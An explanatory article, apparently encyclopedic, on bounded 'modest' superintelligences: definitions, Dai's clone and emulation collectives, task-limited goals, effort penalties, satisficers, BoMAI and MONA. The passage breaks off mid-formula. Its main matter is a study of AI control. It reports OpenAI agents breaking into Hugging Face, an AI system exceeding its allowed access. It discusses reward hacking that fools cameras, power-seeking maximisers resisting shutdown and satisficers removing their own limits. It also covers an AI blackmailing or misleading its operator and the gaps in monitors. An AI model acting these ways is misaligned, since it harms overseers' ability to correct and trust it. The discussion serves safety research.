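# Modest superintelligences: bounded systems as an alternative to fully general superintelligence

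## What is a modest superintelligence?

A modest superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability but works within limits its designers set. They may give it a goal it can complete, cap the effort it spends, restrict its effects on the world, confine it to one field, or build it without any goals of its own. Writers on AI safety discuss such bounded systems as an alternative to a fully general superintelligence, which would far exceed humans in nearly every domain and be able to act across all of them. They hope a bounded system could supply much of the benefit, such as new medicines or engineering designs, with less of the danger. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a related political argument that humanity should not build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human-level ability across most mental work),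 and should build something else instead.

Suppose medical researchers ask for a drug against tuberculosis. A bounded system treats the request as a task with an end. It searches through candidate molecules using a fixed amount of computing time, asks the researchers about anything unclear in the request, returns the best compound it has found, and stops. The researchers then decide whether to make the compound. A fully general superintelligence might return the same molecule, but it could also found a company, run the trials, lobby the regulator and build the factories. Whether it would do any of this depends on its goal. If that goal is to reduce human disease as far as possible, finding the drug is one step in a project with no end. The system would move on to malaria and the other known diseases, and then look for a more secure supply of whatever it needs to keep people well.

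### Superintelligence, maximisers and open-ended goals

Definitions of superintelligence agree that the system must surpass humans, but differ over how far and in how many fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, meant an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, *AI as IA*, 2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues set a much higher bar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They stress that it would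 still be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

Genewein and colleagues also rule out AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Erler and Müller, following Bostrom, call such systems "domain-specific" superintelligences. Their examples are Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. Under the stricter definition, a machine that is superhuman only at drug design is not a superintelligence. The choice of definition matters little here, because the machine raises the same practical questions either way. The other kinds of limit don't raise this problem of definition, because a system with general abilities can still have a small job or a small budget.

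A description of what a system can do leaves open what it will do. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal, including counting the grains of sand on one island. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Arguments about danger usually add an assumption about how the system chooses, namely that it is a maximiser, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that scores how well an outcome serves the agent's goal. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those scores, weighted by probability:

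EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the score of that outcome.

A goal is open-ended if more effort, time or resources could always serve it better. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the example "make as many paperclips as possible", which covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time. It contrasts this with a task, a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space with limited time and effort. "Reduce human disease as far as possible" is open-ended, while "find one compound that passes these tests" looks like a task.

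The last basic idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means to be useful for many different goals. Whatever an agent's goal, it is usually more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these means, even if their final goals have nothing in common.

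A very capable maximiser with an open-ended goal looks dangerous. A superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi, for example, would always have a reason to turn more matter and energy into computers, because more computers yield more digits and no number of digits is ever enough. People might switch it off, so it would have a reason to take that power away from them, and people and their cities are made of matter that it could use. The argument doesn't require malice. Bostrom adds that, with mature technology, a single self-reproducing space probe could open up a large portion of the observable universe, which makes expansion worthwhile even if each extra resource adds very little. Early good behaviour would not prove much, because a system that cooperates with people only to get more digits would stop as soon as it expected more digits from doing otherwise.

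Bostrom attaches conditions to this. An agent that lacks the technology to expand cheaply may not find expansion worthwhile, and an agent among rivals of similar power may find that others already hold the resources. The thesis also predicts what an agent has reason to do rather than its particular acts. In his 2014 book, Bostrom nonetheless took instrumental convergence as a reason to expect existential catastrophe as the default outcome of building a superintelligence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has treated the thesis as an open question, and in a draft paper he uses decision theory to ask which choices instrumental rationality favours for an agent whose desires are picked at random. The argument is about idealised agents, so how well it applies to a real machine depends on how closely that machine resembles a maximiser with a goal of this kind. The designer of a bounded system may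 therefore be able to change the goal, or the way the system pursues it, so that the argument no longer leads to a takeover.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's 2014 book sorts advanced AI into four types according to what the system does for its users. One type is the oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's everyday example is the pocket calculator, a superhuman oracle for a very narrow set of questions. An oracle asked about tuberculosis would return a formula and leave the laboratory work to others.

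A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A participant in the same reading group compared genies to today's industrial robots. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes much the same thing under its own name, an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. A genie could both design and synthesise the tuberculosis drug, and its users could correct it before and during the work if someone notices a problem.

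A sovereign acts autonomously to pursue goals that may lie far in the future. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a sovereign's work as long-term strategic planning and "self-directed, open-ended operations". Some sovereigns might come to rule the world, as the name suggests, but *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI with an office job and no designs on world power would also count. The participant who likened genies to industrial robots classed self-driving cars and automated trading systems as sovereigns.

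Finally, tools are systems that are not designed to pursue goals. For example, a route planner scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. *Superintelligence 15* also describes a hypothetical tool that runs without supervision, continually reading scientific papers and producing good popular science books without steering towards any particular outcome.

These types are less distinct than their names suggest. An oracle may be a tool, or it may be an agent with goals whose only permitted action is to answer. A genie that receives the command "look after public health from now on" has in effect become a sovereign. Bostrom holds that each type could more or less emulate the others. For example, people could ask an oracle, step by step, what a sovereign would do, and then do it. He also doubts that the types have an obvious order of safety, because the safety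 of a system that obeys commands depends on who gives them. *Superintelligence 15* suggests classifying systems on two scales instead: how far the system acts on a set of preferences, and how much continuing say people have in what it does. A label such as "oracle" therefore describes a system's relation to its users more than its power.

### Two senses of "modest"

The phrase "modest superintelligence" originally had a different meaning. In *Modest Superintelligences*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2012) used it for superintelligent entities that people could build without relying on questionable assumptions about the nature of intelligence. He was mainly thinking of the assumption that AI could undergo fast recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI designs a more capable one. Some of his readers doubted that this could happen. Dai answered that a good outcome might still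 be possible through large, well-organised groups of very able minds, such as human clones or computer emulations of a brain.

In Dai's sense, "modest" describes what the builders must assume, not what the result can do. He describes his entities as "capable of taking over the universe", so they could be as powerful as anything Bostrom feared. He wanted them to have that sort of power so that they could prevent existential risks and Malthusian outcomes, in which a population grows until its members live at bare subsistence.

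In the other sense, which concerns bounded systems, a superintelligence is modest in scope. A system can be modest in one sense without being modest in the other. Dai's groups of minds have modest origins but no built-in limit on their power. An oracle produced by runaway self-improvement would be modest in scope, but its construction would depend on the assumption Dai wanted to avoid. Someone who rejects recursive self-improvement as fantasy has a reason to take Dai's proposal seriously, but that belief gives them no particular reason to want a system of limited scope.

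### Five things a designer can bound

A designer who wants limited scope can put the limit in five places. The first is the goal, which can be written as a task that can be finished. The post *The advantage of not being open-ended* recommends completion criteria that the computer can always check for itself. The second is effort. The same post proposes a finite budget of some resource, such as time. Arbital describes the related aim of "mild optimization", under which a system told to paint one car pink paints just one, because it isn't trying very hard to raise its score. The third is side effects. Under this limit, the system would complete its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible.

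A system limited by domain is superhuman in one field and has no comparable ability elsewhere. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, gives language translation as an example of a safe service that might reach superintelligent quality. Microsoft's plans for a "humanist superintelligence" also rely partly on limits of this kind. The remaining option is to limit agency by building a system that predicts or explains but has no goals about what happens in the world. This is the idea behind tools and some oracles.

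A system can be bounded in one of these respects and unbounded in another, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject. Bostrom's example is an agent with the limited final goal of making 32 paperclips. Suppose the agent is a maximiser, and its utility is 1 if there are 32 paperclips that meet the specification and 0 if there are not. Its expected utility is then the probability that it has succeeded. After the last paperclip this might be 0.9999, and another round of inspection might raise it to 0.99999. If inspecting sacrifices nothing the agent cares about, and no other action scores higher, it will keep inspecting and acquiring resources for further inspections without limit.

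Limits in space can fail in a similar way, because a goal that covers a small region can have effects far outside it. Bostrom considers a superintelligence whose goals concern only its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, to calculate better uses for the planet and to defend it. A system confined to chemistry might have the open-ended goal of finding as many active compounds as possible. An agent that may only answer questions might have reason to seek ever more computing power to improve a single answer, if nobody has capped its effort. A genie with a finite order to rid one city of tuberculosis by a certain date could complete it on time and within budget by removing everyone who lives there.

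## Can a superintelligence be assembled from many human-level minds?

Wei Dai's groups of clones or brain emulations have none of these five limits. Dai was sceptical about attempts to build an AI whose goals are good for people, but still thought people could influence the Singularity, the period when new technology, including artificial minds, would transform civilisation. In *Modest Superintelligences*, he argued that an organisation trying to influence it could at least lobby a government to build a group of clones or emulations.

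### From clones to emulations

Dai models the members on the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and design early computers. MSI-1, the smallest of the three groups he describes, consists of human clones with von Neumann's level of intelligence. Their teachers would educate them intensively and indoctrinate them from birth to work together, for example on building MSI-2. MSI-2 and MSI-3 consist of whole brain emulations, computer models that copy a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person did. Both also depend on "institutional controls", ways of running the group that make it more rational and united than a human organisation.

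| Group | Members | Speed of thought | Person-years of thinking per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI-1 | 100,000 clones | human | 100,000 |
| MSI-2 | 10 billion emulations | 10 times human | 100 billion |
| MSI-3 | 10²⁰ emulations | 1,000 times human | 10²³ |

The last column is the number of minds multiplied by their speed. MSI-2 would do about twelve times as much thinking in a year as everyone alive today.

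No stage requires anyone to invent a better kind of mind. The clones would have ordinary human brains, the emulations would be copies of one, and all the growth in power comes from numbers, speed and organisation. The sequence resembles self-improvement because each group builds the next, but it would still work if every step took decades. Dai's claim that the assumptions are modest is strongest for MSI-1. MSI-2 assumes that brain emulation works, and MSI-3 also assumes management tools that Dai says have yet to be invented and enough computers to run 10²⁰ emulations.

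Dai estimates that MSI-1 would cost about $100 billion, or $10 million per clone, and compares this with the cost of the Apollo project. That would pay for 10,000 clones. The 100,000 in his list would cost $1 trillion. His own comments under the post use 10,000, as do most of the calculations below. He thinks the nation that paid would have a reasonable chance of gaining an insurmountable lead in whatever technology drives the Singularity. The lead has to be large because Dai assumes that fast self-improvement is impossible, so a project slightly ahead of its rivals couldn't use it to turn a narrow lead into a decisive one. He expected a narrow lead in brain emulation to spur competitors, and the resulting race to end in the Malthusian world he wanted to prevent.

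One commenter pointed out that nobody could clone a human being in 2012. The method that produced Dolly the sheep would cause huge numbers of miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success. These failures would make each clone more expensive, and they are a moral objection regardless of price. The same commenter also considered embryo selection. Picking the best of six embryos would add perhaps 8 to 12 IQ points, even if geneticists could rank them almost perfectly, which is far too few to produce a von Neumann. Clones also grow up no faster than other children. If a government had started in 2012, the oldest would have turned about 13 in 2026. Another commenter doubted that the project could outpace ordinary technical progress, and developments since then support that doubt.

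Raising thousands of people to want the same thing may be even harder. One reader found reliable indoctrination more far-fetched than the genetics. Others replied that it might not need to be very reliable, because the project could raise more than 10,000 children and keep the ones who turned out as intended. But that requires a test of loyalty, and a child with von Neumann's mind might well recognise the test and pass it without being loyal. Another comment describes a scenario in which the clones agree among themselves, decide that they are a distinct group, and act only on their own values. That would be worse for the sponsor than if the clones quarrelled with each other.

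### Would the clones be von Neumanns?

The best technical objection in the thread concerns regression to the mean. Suppose von Neumann's intelligence was one in a billion, which on a normal distribution (the bell curve) is 6 standard deviations above average, and suppose that genes account for half of the variance in intelligence. A person's score *T*, in standard deviations, is then the sum of a genetic part *G* and a part *E* for everything else, including upbringing and chance events in the growth of the brain:

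*T* = *G* + *E*, with Var(*G*) = Var(*E*) = 0.5

Someone who scores 6 probably had both unusual genes and unusual luck. Since the two parts vary equally, the best guess is that each contributed 3. A clone keeps *G* but gets a new *E*, which is 0 on average. The average clone therefore scores 3, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, the average clone scores 145, compared with 190 for the original.

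Some clones would do much better than the average. The standard deviation of *E* is √0.5, or about 0.71, and the highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The best clone would score about

3 + 3.85 × 0.71 ≈ 5.7,

which is close to von Neumann himself. One commenter expected about a hundred clones in 100,000 to surpass him. That estimate relies on the standard deviation of the whole population, which is 1, when clones differ from each other only in *E*. With 0.71 the answer is about one.

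A stronger objection to cloning comes from comparing the clones with people already alive. Dai said he would be happy with an "MSI-0.9", a project that gathers 10,000 top people, if cloning weren't worth the trouble. In a world of eight billion, the same bell curve puts all of the top 10,000 at about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean or higher. Only about 80 of the 10,000 clones would reach that level. Dai's intuition was that 10,000 copies of the most intelligent person would achieve far more than the 10,000 most intelligent people. That may be true of perfect copies, but clones would not all be as intelligent as the original.

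The inputs are uncertain. If genes accounted for 80% of the variance, the average clone would be at 4.8 and the best of 10,000 near 6.5. If von Neumann's family averaged one standard deviation above the population, his clones would regress towards the family's average, and the typical clone would rise from 3 to 3.5. One participant argued, however, that heritability estimates are an upper limit on the effect of genes. Dai asked whether the best education money could buy would help. It would, but it would have to raise *E* to 3 to bring the average clone up to 6. Only about one person in 90,000 has an *E* that high, and part of *E* is biological chance that no school controls. It is also impossible to check whether the bell curve still fits at 6 standard deviations, where it predicts about eight people in the world.

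MSI-2 avoids most of this objection. An emulation copies a finished brain, including the effects of upbringing and luck, so the project needs only one exceptional person. Von Neumann died in 1957, long before anyone could scan his brain in enough detail, but the project could emulate the best of his clones or a living volunteer instead. If emulation ever works, cloning looks like an expensive way to find a brain to copy.

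### What a group gains and loses

Ten thousand von Neumanns would still have to coordinate. One commenter suspected that Dai had skipped this hard part, and asked why the world's educated population isn't already a superintelligence. The reply in the thread was that people with the same genes and upbringing would have similar values and goals, and so fewer coordination problems. Some readers thought that large projects already count as weakly superintelligent. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers built the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that no single person could have built in any length of time. Others objected that the word loses its meaning if it covers any powerful organisation. Under the strict definition by Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. MSI-1 is itself roughly such a group, so it would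 qualify only if its members' talent or unity gave it a large advantage.

Bostrom calls this kind of system a collective superintelligence, meaning many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general fields far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) applies the idea to AI. Ngo points out that humans took over the world from the chimpanzees because millions of people learned from one another over generations, not because any single human was clever enough to do it. He expects developers to copy any AGI many times to get more work done, and to let the copies share what they find out.

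Ngo then compares a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. A collective can reorganise itself fairly easily, much as people can change how they run a meeting more easily than they can change their brains. But it is less efficient than a single mind, whose parts develop together and fit each other closely. Ngo therefore thinks a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans collaborating. A collective may also be harder to retrain, because when a joint task goes badly, the trainer can't easily tell which member to correct. An agent that begins to learn a useful skill may also disrupt the others for a while, which lowers the group's score and trains the agent to abandon the skill.

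It is less clear which of the two is safer. People might be able to read the messages that members of a collective have to send each other, although one of Ngo's readers objected that agents with limited bandwidth would compress their messages until they looked like noise. Members with different goals may hold each other back, which would make the whole less goal-directed than a single agent. They may also compete, which could push the group towards dangerous behaviour. Ngo concludes that much depends on how developers train the members. Dai also objected to the word "safer" in this discussion. He thinks most kinds of AGI are unsafe, including those with little agency, so reducing a system's agency does not by itself bring a good outcome closer.

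That exchange applies to Dai's own scheme, which relies on a shared upbringing, and later on institutional controls, to make his groups work toward the same goals. This removes the disagreements that might have restrained them. One reader complained that MSI-1 sounded totalitarian. Dai replied that the controls he had in mind for MSI-2 would come as a surprise, and referred the reader to Carl Shulman's paper on emulations and the evolution of "superorganisms".

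### Thousands of AI agents

AI companies now run copies in numbers similar to those of MSI-1, without cloning or emulating anyone. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. These agents are programs that use an AI model to work through a task in many steps. The figure is part of a set of disclosures that began with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). It is three times the number of clones that Dai's $100 billion would buy, but it counts running programs, some of which may be doing small jobs.

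Anthropic can supervise these workers in a way that no employer of clones could. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a human. MSI-2 would need roughly this sort of institutional control. However, the block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Copies can also cooperate on something their developer never wanted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

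OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The agents write code, monitor training runs and fix faults in the research infrastructure, but high-level planning is a minimal fraction of their output. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

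More agents do not make up for a lack of judgement about what to investigate. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 in credits to explore each one. The papers' authors graded the work, and the agents failed. Two papers are a small sample, but the test covered open-ended research, which is what Dai wanted from von Neumann's clones. A large staff that does well-defined tasks is not equivalent to a group of such clones.

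The best outside estimate of the effect on a whole laboratory comes from an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that human researchers remain in control and that most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant. Outsiders can't fully check this, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he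 noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The laboratory as a whole was only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, offers one explanation. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall gain is

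1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *s* = 12, an overall gain of 2 means that *p* is about 55%. Even infinitely fast agents would raise the gain only to 2.2, because people would still do the other 45% at the old speed. The calculation is only illustrative, since the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and the two figures measure different things. But The Decoder reports that Anthropic has met this kind of limit, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck even as the company described a future in which firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

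Such limits may not last, because *p* rises whenever agents take over another part of the work. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the pace keeps rising, AI will be speeding up AI research, the process that Dai did not want to take for granted. A twofold gain under human direction gives doubters some reason to reconsider, although it falls well short of an intelligence explosion. The plan also needed one sponsor to be far ahead of everyone else, but Anthropic and OpenAI both already run large groups of agents.

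## Can a goal be written so that the system stops?

Dai's plan has no point at which his groups of clones or emulations would stop working. A designer who wants a system to stop would naturally start with its goal. Bostrom's paperclip example suggests that a finite goal may not be enough, because the agent had almost certainly made its 32 paperclips but kept inspecting them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts a goal as a task only if limited space, time and effort are enough to satisfy it fully. The condition about effort is the hardest to meet. "Fill this bucket by noon" is limited to one bucket and one morning, but it is a task only if the agent reaches a point where more effort would gain it nothing. Whether it does depends on both what the goal describes and how the agent chooses between plans.

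### The cauldron

Yudkowsky takes his example from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it carries in water until it has flooded the workshop. When he tries to destroy it, it repairs itself and makes more broomsticks, which carry on pouring. Yudkowsky supposes that Mickey set a deadline of 1 pm and that the broomstick is a maximiser with this utility function:

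U(*o*) = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm in outcome *o*, and 0 otherwise

Adding another bucket always makes success slightly more probable, even though this goal looks like a task. The goal concerns one cauldron and nothing that happens after 1 pm, and a cauldron that is 90% full already earns the highest possible score. But a maximiser compares plans by expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never reaches 1, because the broomstick's camera may be faulty or a memory error may have left it with a false record of the last hour. Cromwell's rule, a principle of probability theory, says that nobody should treat a factual claim as completely certain, because no later evidence could then change their mind.

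Suppose the broomstick is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, and each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. After *n* extra buckets its expected utility is

EU(*n*) = 1 − 0.01/2ⁿ

The first extra bucket raises this from 0.99 to 0.995, and the tenth takes it to about 0.99999. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the broomstick loses nothing by continuing. In practice, more water would soon stop reducing the doubt, because the camera might still be faulty. The broomstick would then do better to install a second camera or keep Mickey away from the cauldron. Even the deadline gives it a reason to expand, because several broomsticks can pour more water by 1 pm than one can.

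### A price on effort

An obvious remedy is to make effort count against the score. If each extra bucket costs 0.001, the broomstick's choices look like this:

| Extra buckets | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from the last bucket | Total cost | Score after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.9955 |
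| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.003 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | 0.004 | 0.995375 |

The penalty for the fourth bucket would exceed its benefit, so the broomstick stops after three. The penalty doesn't have to be set very accurately. The number of extra buckets is log₂(0.01/penalty), rounded down, so a penalty a thousand times lower would lead to 13 extra buckets instead of three. If the penalty is too high, however, the broomstick never starts. For example, if an empty cauldron holds 100 buckets and the penalty is 0.02 per bucket, the 90 buckets needed for success carry a total penalty of 1.8, while success is worth at most 1.

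The stopping point depends on the penalty covering all the effort that the agent sets in motion. Suppose making a second broomstick takes as much effort as carrying two buckets, and the designer has penalized only the first broomstick's own work. The helper could pour until 1 pm with no further penalty and bring the probability close to 1. The score would be about 0.998, which beats the 0.99575 for stopping after three buckets. With these numbers, the first broomstick scores higher by making any helper that takes less than about four buckets of effort to make.

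The designer could also count the effort of any helpers the broomstick makes, and of the helpers that those helpers make. But the broomstick might divert a stream into the workshop or persuade a neighbour to carry water, and it isn't obvious how to measure either as effort. An agent penalised for effort is still a maximiser, so it will look for plans that involve effort the designer didn't count.

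### Ceilings and thresholds

The cauldron's utility function has a ceiling, since no outcome can score more than 1. Arbital calls this a "satisficing utility function", because every outcome is either satisfactory or not and nothing is better than satisfactory. The ceiling doesn't stop a maximiser, because it still prefers actions that make a score of 1 more likely.

A satisficer's rule for choosing is to accept any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold, such as 0.95. A broomstick that is 99% sure of success has already passed, so it can stop without pouring any extra buckets. Yudkowsky thinks this is finally a task, at least "so far as we know". A plan either passes or fails, so once one passes, a more laborious plan can't satisfy the rule any better.

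For the same reason, the rule doesn't discourage the broomstick from flooding the workshop. A flood also fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95, so the plan is acceptable, as is a plan that fills the cauldron neatly and destroys the world after 1 pm. The satisficer's choice among acceptable plans depends on how it searches. If it considers simple plans first, it will probably carry a few buckets and stop, but if it considers a fire hose first, it has no reason to look further.

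Setting the threshold is also difficult. With the numbers above, a threshold of 0.9999 would require seven extra buckets, which is harmless. But suppose that every ordinary way of finding a tuberculosis drug has at most a 0.8 probability of success. A threshold of 0.95 would then leave only plans that use extraordinary resources. The designer would need to know roughly how likely a reasonable plan is to succeed before setting the threshold.

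A satisficer may not remain a satisficer. Arbital's list of open problems points out that rewriting itself as a maximiser could be an acceptable plan, since a maximiser would be very likely to fill the cauldron. Building a separate maximiser and leaving the job to it could be acceptable for the same reason. Yudkowsky therefore says that a satisficer is not reflectively stable, meaning that it may approve changes that remove its own limits. It has no particular reason to make such a change, but its rule doesn't exclude it. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better part of a trusted set of plans, and impact measures, which penalise side effects, are attempts to make the milder plans more likely. A theorem about non-maximising agents suggests that giving up maximisation alone doesn't remove the tendency to seek power.

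### Limits inside the system

Even a perfect rule for the cauldron would cover only the system's main goal. An advanced AI would contain many smaller processes, which might manage its memory, search for plans or improve its picture of the world. Arbital describes a process that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, which is an open-ended goal even if the system as a whole only has to fill a cauldron.

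The same could happen in a system that looks for a tuberculosis drug. Its main goal might be to return one compound that passes a fixed list of tests, while one of its components tries to predict as accurately as possible how molecules bind to a protein. More data and computing power would nearly always improve those predictions. If that component can influence what the system does, the system again has a use for unlimited resources. The designer could require a certain accuracy and cap the hours of computing, but would have to do this for every process that can affect the system's behaviour. This is especially hard if the processes developed during training and nobody wrote them down.

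Stopping the main system may not stop the processes it has started. In Arbital's example, someone presses the abort button when an AI is halfway through building nanomachines, and the nanomachines have to switch off too. Yudkowsky regards giving an AI a goal it can finish as a first step that would make further safety features easier to build and more useful.

### Goals that end with an episode

The 1 pm deadline limits which results count, but not how the broomstick achieves them. A fast enough agent could take over a city before 1 pm if that made a full cauldron more likely. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a time limit with a physical barrier, so that power over the outside world would come too late to be useful.

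Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. Its computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Every episode has a time limit, and the next one starts only when an operator returns.

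BoMAI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. Suppose it works out how to persuade the operator to release a program that would take over a bank. The program could start only after the operator had left, and by then BoMAI would already have received all the reward it cares about, so the takeover would add nothing to its score. An outside helper would be useless for the same reason, which avoids the problem of the uncounted broomsticks. This protection depends on the sealed room as well as the time limit. With an internet connection, the same agent might seize control of its reward before the episode ended.

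BoMAI must also believe that outside events can't affect its reward, and it has to learn how the world works. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the operator types, or whatever number a certain memory cell in the computer contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit all of BoMAI's observations. Under the memory theory, BoMAI could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the contents of the cell.

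Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising theories that need a lot of memory. Before BoMAI has seen any evidence, it gives each theory a probability proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells that the theory needs for its calculations during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A theory in which outside events can change the reward has to keep track of the outside world while the episode is running. A safer theory can treat that world as frozen until the door opens. If the dangerous theory needs ten more cells, then β = 0.5 makes it about 1,000 times less probable at the start, and β = 0.1 makes it ten billion times less probable. The difference persists as long as both theories predict equally well.

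The paper calls a theory benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions have caused. The safety theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign theories approaches 1. The paper also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in exploratory episodes that become rare as BoMAI learns. The authors expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, but they don't prove this.

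The proofs rely on strong assumptions. The theories BoMAI considers must include the true theory of the world, and its models of the mentor must include one that matches how the mentor actually chooses. BoMAI therefore has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives, which makes the design hopelessly impractical. The proofs also assume that every dangerous theory that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true one. To support this, Cohen and colleagues compared programs on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Among the programs with above-median scores, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This is only weak evidence about the memory needed to model a room and the planet around it. A further assumption is that nobody has tampered with the computer.

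The safety theorem covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior and gives no date after which it is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period should be safe too, because BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it understands the outside world well enough to form elaborate plans there. However, a severe memory penalty could slow this learning, because it initially favors small but false theories over the true one.

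BoMAI might also give answers that are convincing but wrong, because the operator can only reward what seems right. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error. For example, a team of operators could ask in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. They are more worried about blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But they argue that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works if the operator recognises the danger, but not if the operator carries out a harmful plan believing it is a cure. BoMAI would have no incentive to cause or prevent that harm.

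### Looking one step ahead

No one can run BoMAI, but developers can train real models with a similarly short time horizon. In comments under Arbital's list of open problems, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests a way to do this without writing a complete goal. An AI told to paint all the cars pink would treat the instruction as evidence about which individual steps its user would approve of. The user would presumably reject steps with huge side effects, so the AI could learn to avoid them. Christiano hopes to turn most of Yudkowsky's open problems into ordinary learning problems like this one. Christiano says Yudkowsky doubts that learning will reliably solve them.

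Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, *MONA*, at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. Christiano mentions a robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot but instead put it far away, where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would succeed alone. These are harder to detect because each step can look innocent.

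In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. At step *i*, the agent learns to maximise

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

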